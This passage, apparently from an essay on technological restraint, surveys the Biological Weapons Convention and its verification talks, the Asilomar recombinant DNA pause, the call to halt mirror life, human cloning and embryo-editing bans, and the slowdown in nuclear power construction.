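A major clue had come in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after workers at a military plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also cites witnesses who put the deaths at about 105 and an article that put them as high as 1,000. The true number is unknown, partly because the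 KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but Meselson thought for years that the Soviet story about meat was plausible. He could not take a team to the city until 1992. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Inspectors with a right to visit could have found the same pattern in 1979.

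In 1984 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme, but it had no conclusive proof. The evidence came from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik, who went to Britain in 1989, and Alibek, who went to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the programme had broken the convention and ordered it to stop. Russia now again denies that the programme ever existed. Outsiders still cannot enter the most important military laboratories, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about whether Russia has dismantled what it inherited.

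### Did giving up a weak weapon count?

A technological determinist can easily dismiss the American decision, because Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought nearly useless and kept thousands of nuclear bombs.

The decision was still restraint in the ordinary sense, because the United States could have kept the weapons, its generals wanted to, and its main rival was known to be interested in them. It is good evidence against the claim that competition forces every great power to match its rivals, so that no country ever stops first. But Nixon gave up very little, and he kept chemical weapons, which suggests that he would have decided differently about anything he thought he might need. The case is therefore poor evidence that countries would give up a weapon with no substitute.

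Countries without nuclear weapons gave up more, because for them biological weapons were the cheap alternative that Meselson worried about. Nearly all of them have joined the convention, and most seem to have kept to it. But Iraq signed and built biological weapons anyway, South Africa ran a secret programme while a full member, and Israel and Egypt, which had fought each other repeatedly, stayed out of the convention for decades.

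Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread (*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026). His claim is difficult to test, because weapons that are unreliable in battle might not have spread much even without a treaty.

The ban still made the weapons less useful to the Soviet Union, which broke it. Soviet officials kept the programme more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners and analysts in the early 1990s, and Zilinskas found that the words "biology" and "biological" never appear in the two volumes of results. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and it is hard to fit into a war plan when few planners know about it.

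The Soviet programme is still about the best historical evidence for the competitive claim, because the Soviet Union sped up its work after the United States stopped. But it is difficult to name anything the Soviet Union gained, and the programme's largest known group of victims was in Sverdlovsk.

The Americans were wrong about Soviet compliance for 17 years, but the mistake did them little harm because their nuclear weapons deterred an attack the whole time. An unverified ban would be reckless for a technology that could give a country that cheated a decisive lead in a year or two. Biological weapons had limited military value, which made them easy to ban without checks and meant that cheating did little damage to the balance of power. We therefore cannot infer from this case how an unverified ban would work for something more valuable.

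Apart from its strategic dangers, cheating also created a risk of accidental outbreaks. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak in Sverdlovsk ended without spreading widely. An accident with a contagious disease might have spread to other cities or countries.

### The talks on verification, 2001 to 2026

Negotiators spent years in the 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added compliance checks to the convention. In 2001 the United States refused to support it, arguing that the checks would miss real cheats and expose both companies' secrets and its own defensive research. Fluegel reports that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible.

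Accusations have continued. The U.S. State Department's report on compliance with arms-control agreements (2025) has separate entries under the convention for China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department said nobody had verified that China dismantled an offensive programme that ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. China says it never had such a programme.

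In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. By December Fluegel had seen no further action. Specialists disagreed about how much AI could help, but none expected it to solve the problem alone.

The slower official route is a working group that the members set up in 2022. It decides by consensus, so any one country can block it. When it met in August 2026, delegates spent some of their time working out whether "biannually" in an earlier text meant twice a year or every two years. By the end of the week they had informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, but the rest included some of the hardest questions, such as export restrictions. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, while the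 United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode without a deal, CBW Events reported.

The group's last scheduled week began on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He urged the delegates to reach consensus that week so that a review conference could adopt their recommendations in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Even if they reach consensus, the convention will not get inspectors, because the draft only proposes another working group to discuss verification. In August, the delegates were still arguing over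 what that group could discuss and whether any resulting arrangements could be binding.

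## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: two pauses called by biologists

In 1974, some of the biologists who invented genetic engineering were worried enough about it to ask scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Scientists did so, although no treaty or law required it. Fifty years later, another group of biologists went further and asked that nobody create *mirror life*, a kind of organism still years beyond anyone's ability to make, unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

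### The Berg letter

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular places and leave ends that stick to other pieces cut in the same way. Researchers can use these enzymes to insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the gene too. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues used this method to make the bacterium *E. coli* resist an antibiotic.

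Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already run into a safety problem with his recombinant DNA, which included genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried about what would happen if such DNA got into *E. coli*, which also lives in people's intestines. Berg did not plan to put it there, but he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he stopped. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many people entering the field were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

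In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before doing the same with DNA from animals themselves. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also asked for safety research, an international meeting, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American work of this kind.

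Boyer and Cohen, who had the biggest head start, were among the 11 who signed, and so were offering to give some of it up. Many scientists protested, but the pause lasted seven months and, according to the National Library of Medicine's history, was universally observed.

Time's *Doomsday* compared the letter to the 1939 attempt to keep fission research secret, which failed when Joliot-Curie refused to join. Berg's group had an easier task because few laboratories had mastered the technique, and a scientist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas the physicists thought they might lose a war.

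### Asilomar and the rules that followed

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had come because they feared the dangers of recombinant DNA research, but Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that they were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". They decided, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution.

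| Level of risk | Type of experiment | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth |
| Moderate | The new organism could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inward, weakened bacteria |
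| High | The damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

Some experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with toxin genes. The participants put most trust in a new precaution, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed that the rules should be strictest at the start and change as people learned more.

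Asilomar is close to a precedent for a conditional pause, but the condition was loose. The letter asked people to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The participants then chose the precautions at the same meeting where they decided to restart, when most of them were eager to get back to work. They accepted some further delay, though, because the weakened bacteria that many experiments required were not ready yet.

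The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. It graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacteria from EK1 to EK3. For EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to test the bacteria by feeding them to animals. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Compliance was good, but in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to repeat the work with an approved one.

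The danger was much smaller than the biologists who signed the letter had feared. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* rarely settles in the human gut. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that mice did not become infected when they swallowed bacteria carrying the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. The NIH had begun to relax its guidelines the year before, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

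This evidence is about ordinary research, though, and the worst experiments on the 1974 list could be dangerous if someone did them to cause harm. Soviet weapons scientists later made disease-causing bacteria that resisted antibiotics. The biologists worried too much about accidents in university laboratories, and Asilomar's agenda did not include deliberate misuse.

### What Asilomar left out

The historian Charles Weiner criticised Asilomar's organisers for excluding possible abuses of the research and the genetic alteration of people, and for concentrating on "the means, not the ends". GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified crops, quoted him before a meeting to mark Asilomar's 50th anniversary.

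In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy, argues more broadly that the meeting reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules for controversial technologies, and that physical danger should be the main concern. As a result, she says, the participants failed to anticipate the disputes that genetic engineering later caused around the world. J. Benjamin Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that self-regulation protects scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually makes the public distrust them.

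The participants did have an interest in the outcome, since they wanted to resume their work and avoid new laws. But the narrow agenda probably also helped them reach agreement in four days, because safety measures such as gloves and airlocks are much easier to agree on than whether anyone should alter human genes.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents from outside the field to review them. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, and the council agreed. That people with no stake in the research reached nearly the same answer suggests the scientists hadn't been too easy on themselves about safety. The panel might have been less lenient on the questions that Asilomar avoided.

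According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), raising the alarm also brought Berg public outcry and threats of regulation, and he didn't want to answer when asked whether he regretted it. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

The anniversary meeting in February 2025 was broader. About 300 people from six continents attended, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, and they discussed security and the environment as well as laboratory safety. They issued public appeals called "entreaties". Each needed the support of only 10% of those present, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. About 30 people could therefore issue one, so an entreaty is weak evidence of what the whole meeting thought. Campaigners still questioned the meeting's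 democratic legitimacy in an open statement, published in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

Another Asilomar might not work as well. In 1974, a letter in a journal could reach nearly everyone who could do the experiments. Michigan Public (2025) reported concern at the anniversary that the tools are now so cheap and widespread that another such meeting is hard to imagine.

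### Mirror life and the warning of December 2024

One of the calls for a pause was about mirror life. Many molecules can exist in two forms, mirror images of each other like left and right hands. Living things almost always use only one form. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would use the opposite form throughout. It could work as well as its ordinary counterpart, but its molecules would fit badly with those of ordinary living things, as a left hand does in a right-hand glove.

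Immune systems rely on that fit. They recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, then cut up the germs' proteins to help direct the attack. In experiments, individual mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system usually clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply without limit. Mirror bacteria might also spread in soil and water, because the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

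Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues made this argument in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024). They could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, that rules forbid research with that aim and that funders not support it, unless compelling evidence emerges that the dangers are not extraordinary. They did not want new limits on ordinary research into mirror molecules, some of which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

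They thought containment would be inadequate. High-security laboratories have accidents, and if someone built a mirror bacterium that could not survive outside the lab, someone else could later remove that safeguard. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could protect whole ecosystems.

The authors included Nobel laureates and specialists in immunity, ecology and plant disease. Most had doubted at first that mirror bacteria could be a major threat. Some had hoped to make them and gave up those plans because of the danger, which makes their warning more convincing than one about other people's work. One signer, the Harvard geneticist George Church, had helped to popularise the idea. *Regenesis*, his book with Ed Regis, proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other living things, according to *From mRNA stabilisation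 to mirror life*. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation also backed the idea, giving $4 million as recently as 2019 to a project to design and build mirror cells.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the warning as a call for a moratorium. The pause is conditional but could easily last for ever. The pause proposed in the 1974 letter was to last until a meeting a few months away, whereas this one has no end date and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to start.

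### The response in 2025 and 2026

The authors believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and several American funders have said they will not support such work. John Glass, one of the authors, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The entreaty at the anniversary meeting repeated the warning's main recommendation, and the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, went further and proposed a precautionary global moratorium.

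In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, said jointly that mirror organisms "should never be created". Neither organisation can bind its government, but the statement suggests that mirror life has not become a contest between the two countries, as AI has. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends international guardrails well before anyone can make such an organism. By July the British government had promised to work on the risks, including through international discussions, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on biological dangers.

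Hardly any of this is binding. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told The Biologist he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. He called the moratorium a simple request. He and his colleagues disagree with some drug and biotechnology researchers over less direct work, such as making mirror versions of certain cell components. These components could make mirror molecules easier to manufacture, but developing them would also bring a mirror organism closer.

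The evidence is also incomplete. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The claim about immune systems is less certain, partly because some of the sugars that immune cells use to recognise foreign material occur in different mirror forms in different species. Fady thinks laboratories could test whether the immune system would notice mirror bacteria without making anything that brings mirror life closer. This matters for a conditional pause, because nobody could meet the condition if the only way to prove mirror bacteria safe were to build some.

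Other people question how the debate has developed. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* points out that it has focused mostly on the dangers. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a discussion in Geneva, notes that mainstream public agencies paid for the early research, while philanthropies linked to longtermism have supported much of the effort to publicise the risk. This is a reason to want wider participation, but it doesn't explain why scientists who had wanted to make mirror organisms changed their minds.

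Weiner's complaint about means and ends also applies to at least one of the new meetings. In 2025 Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, brought together more than 125 people to discuss safety. According to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), they discussed how governance could develop alongside the science "rather than debating whether such work should ever occur". The warning had mainly been about whether the work should occur.

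### What each pause gave up

The 1974 pause did little harm. As the participants at Asilomar acknowledged, nobody had yet found a practical use for recombinant DNA, so no company lost sales and no patient lost an existing treatment. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1978 its scientists and their partners produced human insulin in bacteria, and the insulin went on sale in 1982. If the seven-month pause delayed everything that followed by seven months, some patients were worse off, but the industry still grew enormously.

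The later safety rules inconvenienced researchers more than the pause had. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a military laboratory in England because it could not find a suitable high-security laboratory in the United States. Genentech's partners built their gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, which let them work under looser rules. The strict rules changed how scientists made insulin and who made it first, but didn't stop them from making it.

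A permanent ban would have been a terrible mistake, because it would have deprived the world of cheap human insulin, the modern hepatitis B vaccine and many current drugs for cancer and arthritis. Someone who makes the inductive version of the precedent objection could fairly say that biologists raised a false alarm in 1974 and may have done so again.

The dangers of mirror life are harder to test safely than those of recombinant DNA. Researchers tested recombinant bacteria in small steps, starting with weakened strains, and could have stopped if mice had fallen ill. They can test mirror molecules in the same way, but the release of a single robust mirror bacterium might be impossible to reverse. The warning about mirror life is also based on a specific mechanism that researchers have partly tested, whereas the 1974 letter was based mostly on ignorance of the risks.

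"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", the 2024 warning, argues that little would be lost by giving up mirror bacteria, even permanently. They might help to manufacture mirror drugs or serve as living treatments, but there are other ways to do both. Early enthusiasts for mirror life had a larger hope, that industry could use microbes that never catch infections. Nobody earns money from any of this yet, so no company has had much reason to fight the proposal.

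Their estimate of the benefits could be badly wrong, since nobody at Asilomar could have listed the products that came out of recombinant DNA. But mirror life would need to be extremely valuable to justify even a small risk. Suppose it saved industry $10 billion a year. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing a year's output would cancel the saving, even before counting any deaths.

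The pause on mirror life is easy to keep for now because nobody can make a mirror organism. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, gave up experiments they could have started immediately. The scientists who have renounced mirror life sacrificed research goals and grants, but none has had to give up a working method or a profitable product. Estimates of when mirror organisms might become possible range from 10 to 30 years from now, and by then the work may be cheap enough for people who never agreed to the pause.

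That is a good reason to make binding rules before there are companies to oppose them. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told *The Biologist* that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough, but that many experts changed their minds after considering how mirror life might come about. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that American policymakers start now on laws and treaties, which take a long time to make, and treat defences against mirror organisms as a limited fallback.

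## Human cloning and nuclear power: two technologies held back

Human cloning and nuclear power are harder tests of restraint than mirror life because scientists have already cloned human embryos and engineers have run power reactors since the 1950s. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) lists human cloning and the genetic engineering of future generations among technologies that humanity could have pursued but chose not to. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would bring benefits too slowly to be a real temptation, and that nuclear power was easy to refuse because other fuels could replace it.

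### From Dolly to a patchwork of bans

To clone an animal, a scientist replaces an egg's nucleus, which holds most of its DNA, with the nucleus of a cell from the animal being copied. If the egg develops, a surrogate mother can give birth to a near-exact genetic copy. The Roslin Institute near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep this way in July 1996 and announced her birth the following February. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

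Governments reacted within weeks. In March 1997 President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, and a national bioethics commission soon agreed that it was not yet safe to try. In January 1998 members of the Council of Europe began signing a protocol against human cloning, which binds the countries that ratify it. In November 2001 a British court ruled that the existing law on embryos did not cover clones, and Parliament passed a ban within three weeks. The United States never passed a federal ban, although several states have their own. Greely (2020), in *‘A real mystery’*, points out that many countries have never banned human cloning.

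Many people thought none of this would matter. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* collects predictions from *Wired*, which published Joy's essay. Richard Seed, a physicist who had promised to clone a person before anyone could outlaw it, wrote there in 1998, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." A February 2001 cover story predicted a human clone within 12 months. The head of one biotechnology company told the magazine that somebody was surely doing it already.

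Nobody has ever documented the birth of a cloned human. In 2002 Brigitte Boisselier, a chemist whose company had links to a UFO religion, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced any evidence. Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* describes every such claim since Dolly the sheep as unfounded.

### A treaty that failed although governments agreed

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding UN treaty to ban *reproductive cloning*, which aims at the birth of a child. They wanted to leave until later the question of *research cloning*, in which scientists make cloned embryos for their stem cells. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains that both countries already banned research cloning at home but doubted that a treaty covering both kinds could win consensus. The United States, Spain and the Vatican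 wanted to ban both at once, while Britain, China and Singapore wanted to keep research cloning legal. By autumn 2002 about 40 countries supported banning both, enough to block the narrower treaty. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the subject.

In March 2005, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity, passing it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The vote had little to do with cloned babies. According to the press release from the United Nations (2005), China, India and France voted against the declaration while repeating that they opposed reproductive cloning, and Singapore's delegate said that there was still unanimity on banning it.

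So governments failed to agree on a ban that nearly all of them wanted, because some insisted on settling a harder question in the same treaty. The lack of a treaty has had no visible consequences so far, but it would matter much more if some country had badly wanted clones.

### He Jiankui and the embryo-editing companies

*Heritable gene editing* changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. The editing had little medical justification, because although the fathers had HIV, clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm.

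A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and in 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. In a January 2026 interview, He called the children healthy, but Zimmer (2026) notes that nobody has independently evaluated them.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on gene-edited babies. The moratorium would last for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself, following public notice and debate. Governments never agreed to a global moratorium. In 2025, three scientific and industry organisations asked for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

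Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a passage of about 100 words that the US Congress has added to its spending bills every year for about a decade. The passage stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. If Congress left it out one year, companies could start applying to run such trials.

Three American start-ups were exploring gene-edited babies in 2025. Two, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The third, Preventive, has raised about $30 million and has looked at working in the United Arab Emirates, Business Standard (2025) reported. The company says it will not move to human trials until it has established safety.

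Cathy Tie, a cofounder of Manhattan Genomics, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. She has promised to operate only in the United States, but has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal prohibition (Center for Genetics and Society, *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). In September the company was still trying to show that its technology's benefits outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

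The science is improving too. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR to cut out a mutation that causes blindness, and about half the embryos failed to repair the cut properly. Some lost a whole chromosome. In June 2026 the same laboratory reported much better results with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. It found none of the extensive damage seen in 2020, but some embryos were still *mosaics*, with the change in only some of their cells. Clinics can safely test only a few cells from an embryo, so they could easily miss a mosaic.

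Aguirre's list is therefore right about cloning but overstates the restraint on embryo editing. One determined scientist was enough to break it, and it survives partly because embryos are still difficult to edit.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a counterexample to their theory, but its slow payoff explains why no government raced to pursue it. A country that had cloned its best physicists straight after Dolly would now have a few adults in their late twenties, some of whom might not have chosen physics.

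The lack of a quick economic or military advantage does not explain why no clinic has tried to clone a human. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which creates embryos in a laboratory, gave countries no such advantage either, yet it spread around the world. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told Zimmer that people had used it 15 million times since 1978. Parents wanted children, and with IVF they could have them in nine months. Seed and the writers at *Wired* likewise expected cloning to spread because rich or grieving customers would want it, not because states would compete over it.

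Safety is a stronger explanation. Only a handful of cloned animal embryos survive to birth, and many of those animals have health problems later, according to Medical Xpress (2016). In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They put 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. When they used cells from adult monkeys, a closer match to cloning a living person, 181 embryos in 42 surrogates led to two births, and both infants soon died. No respectable clinic could offer patients those odds. But He Jiankui went ahead despite the danger, and breeders turned cloning horses and dogs into a business despite the failures.

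Demand for cloning has also been weak. Most infertile couples can use IVF or a donor, and few people want a child who is a copy of somebody. Research cloning might have improved the technique anyway, but in 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed how to turn ordinary adult cells into something like embryonic stem cells. Scientists then had much less reason to perfect cloned human embryos, although one team finally made some that yielded stem cells in 2013.

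Moral objections made human cloning even harder to attempt. Karpf points out that a secret university project would have needed a whole team willing to deceive an ethics board and risk their jobs for a procedure that would probably fail. The objections could hold cloning back without persuading everyone, as long as they made skilled people and respectable funding hard to find.

The explanations overlap. Cloning stayed unsafe partly because few people worked on it, and few people worked on it partly because they disapproved. But embryo editing is a useful comparison. It also faces moral objections and serious dangers, and would also take a generation to benefit a country, yet people have already tried it and investors are paying for more. The main difference seems to be that there is more demand for editing than for cloning.

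Medical need accounts for only a small part of the interest in embryo editing. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which found that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could hypothetically benefit from editing, because other couples at risk could have a healthy child by screening their embryos. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, told a 2025 conference that the technique was really for enhancement and that most people there wanted smarter babies. It is doubtful that editing could produce them, since hundreds or thousands of genes influence traits like intelligence and Egli thinks the limit may be around five edits per embryo.

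### How reactor building slowed

Nuclear power is a stronger example than cloning of a technology held back, because it had paying customers and powerful companies behind it. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, a record. They cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and they ordered none between 1978 and 2008. In total, they cancelled about 120 of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered.

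The slowdown was international. Construction began on 44 reactors worldwide in 1976, but on only a handful a year in the 1990s. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and had fallen to about 9% by 2024. Countries mostly held back nuclear power's growth while keeping existing plants running, and American reactors still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

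A few countries went further. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, after 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany shut eight reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and closed its last three in April 2023.

### Cost, rules, accidents and protest

American reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which people often blame for the slowdown. A reactor core partly melted, but the accident released little radiation and had no detectable effect on public health. Construction costs had also risen before the accident. A 2016 study of 349 reactors by Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that costs before interest roughly tripled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished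 before the accident.

Utilities cancelled reactors partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it in a decade. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to about 2.5% a year, which adds only 28% in a decade. Utilities that had ordered reactors expecting the faster growth had to pay for them at high interest rates while demand grew slowly. They cancelled many coal plants as well. Dropping a project because nobody will buy the electricity is not restraint in any useful sense, so the total number of cancelled reactors overstates how much people gave up on purpose.

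The effect of regulation on costs is harder to isolate. American regulators kept changing safety requirements while plants were under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed 72% of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. New rules cause some of these expenses, because plants have to be redesigned and checked, and bad management causes some too, but the accounts do not separate the two.

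In some places, opposition was clearly decisive. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, finished at a cost of around $6 billion, never sold power commercially because state and local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. In 1976, California passed a law forbidding new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The condition sounds reasonable, but nobody had met it by 2025, so the pause was still in force. The law is a good example for anyone who worries that a temporary halt could quietly become permanent.

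### Why France kept building

France started with much the same technology, a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse. In March 1974, a few months after oil prices quadrupled, its government announced a programme to build reactors quickly. The state-owned utility EDF built dozens of them in series, using standard designs, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8% to about 75% by 1990. Costs rose in France too, but far more slowly than in the United States.

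EDF could borrow with state backing and reuse a design across sites. Opponents also had fewer chances to stop a plant in court or at a local hearing, but President François Mitterrand did cancel one at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981 after years of protest.

The French record makes it difficult to argue that reactors were simply too expensive. It also shows that a country that stops building them for 20 years loses some of its ability to do so. EDF began a new type of reactor at Flamanville in 2007, expecting it to cost €3.3 billion and take about five years. It first supplied power in December 2024, at a cost of more than €13 billion. American builders completed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 for about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion.

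### What people burned instead

Where utilities did not build reactors, they mostly burned coal and gas, and smoke from power stations kills people through heart and lung disease. A 2007 study in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated the deaths in Europe per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. We can compare ways of replacing that output using their death rates and each fuel's typical life-cycle emissions.

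| Fuel | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year for one reactor's output | Carbon dioxide equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 | 6.5 million tonnes |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 | 3.9 million tonnes |
| Nuclear, without major accidents | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.1 million tonnes |

If American utilities had finished 60 of the roughly 120 reactors they cancelled, and each had replaced coal for 30 years, they would have prevented about 350,000 deaths at the European rate. That rate may be too high for the United States. A 2023 study in *Science* attributed 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 to American coal plants, which works out to about 13 per terawatt-hour and would lower the estimate to about 180,000. If the reactors had replaced gas instead, the figure would be about 40,000.

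Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, then at NASA, used the same kind of method in 2013 for reactors that countries did build. They assumed that coal would have supplied most of the electricity otherwise, and estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of emissions between 1971 and 2009. In 2017, Peter Lang, an Australian researcher, estimated that the slowdown had led to up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions worldwide. He assumed that the falling costs and fast growth of the early years would otherwise have continued. His figures are best read as upper limits, because costs had begun to rise for reasons that might have stopped the boom anyway.

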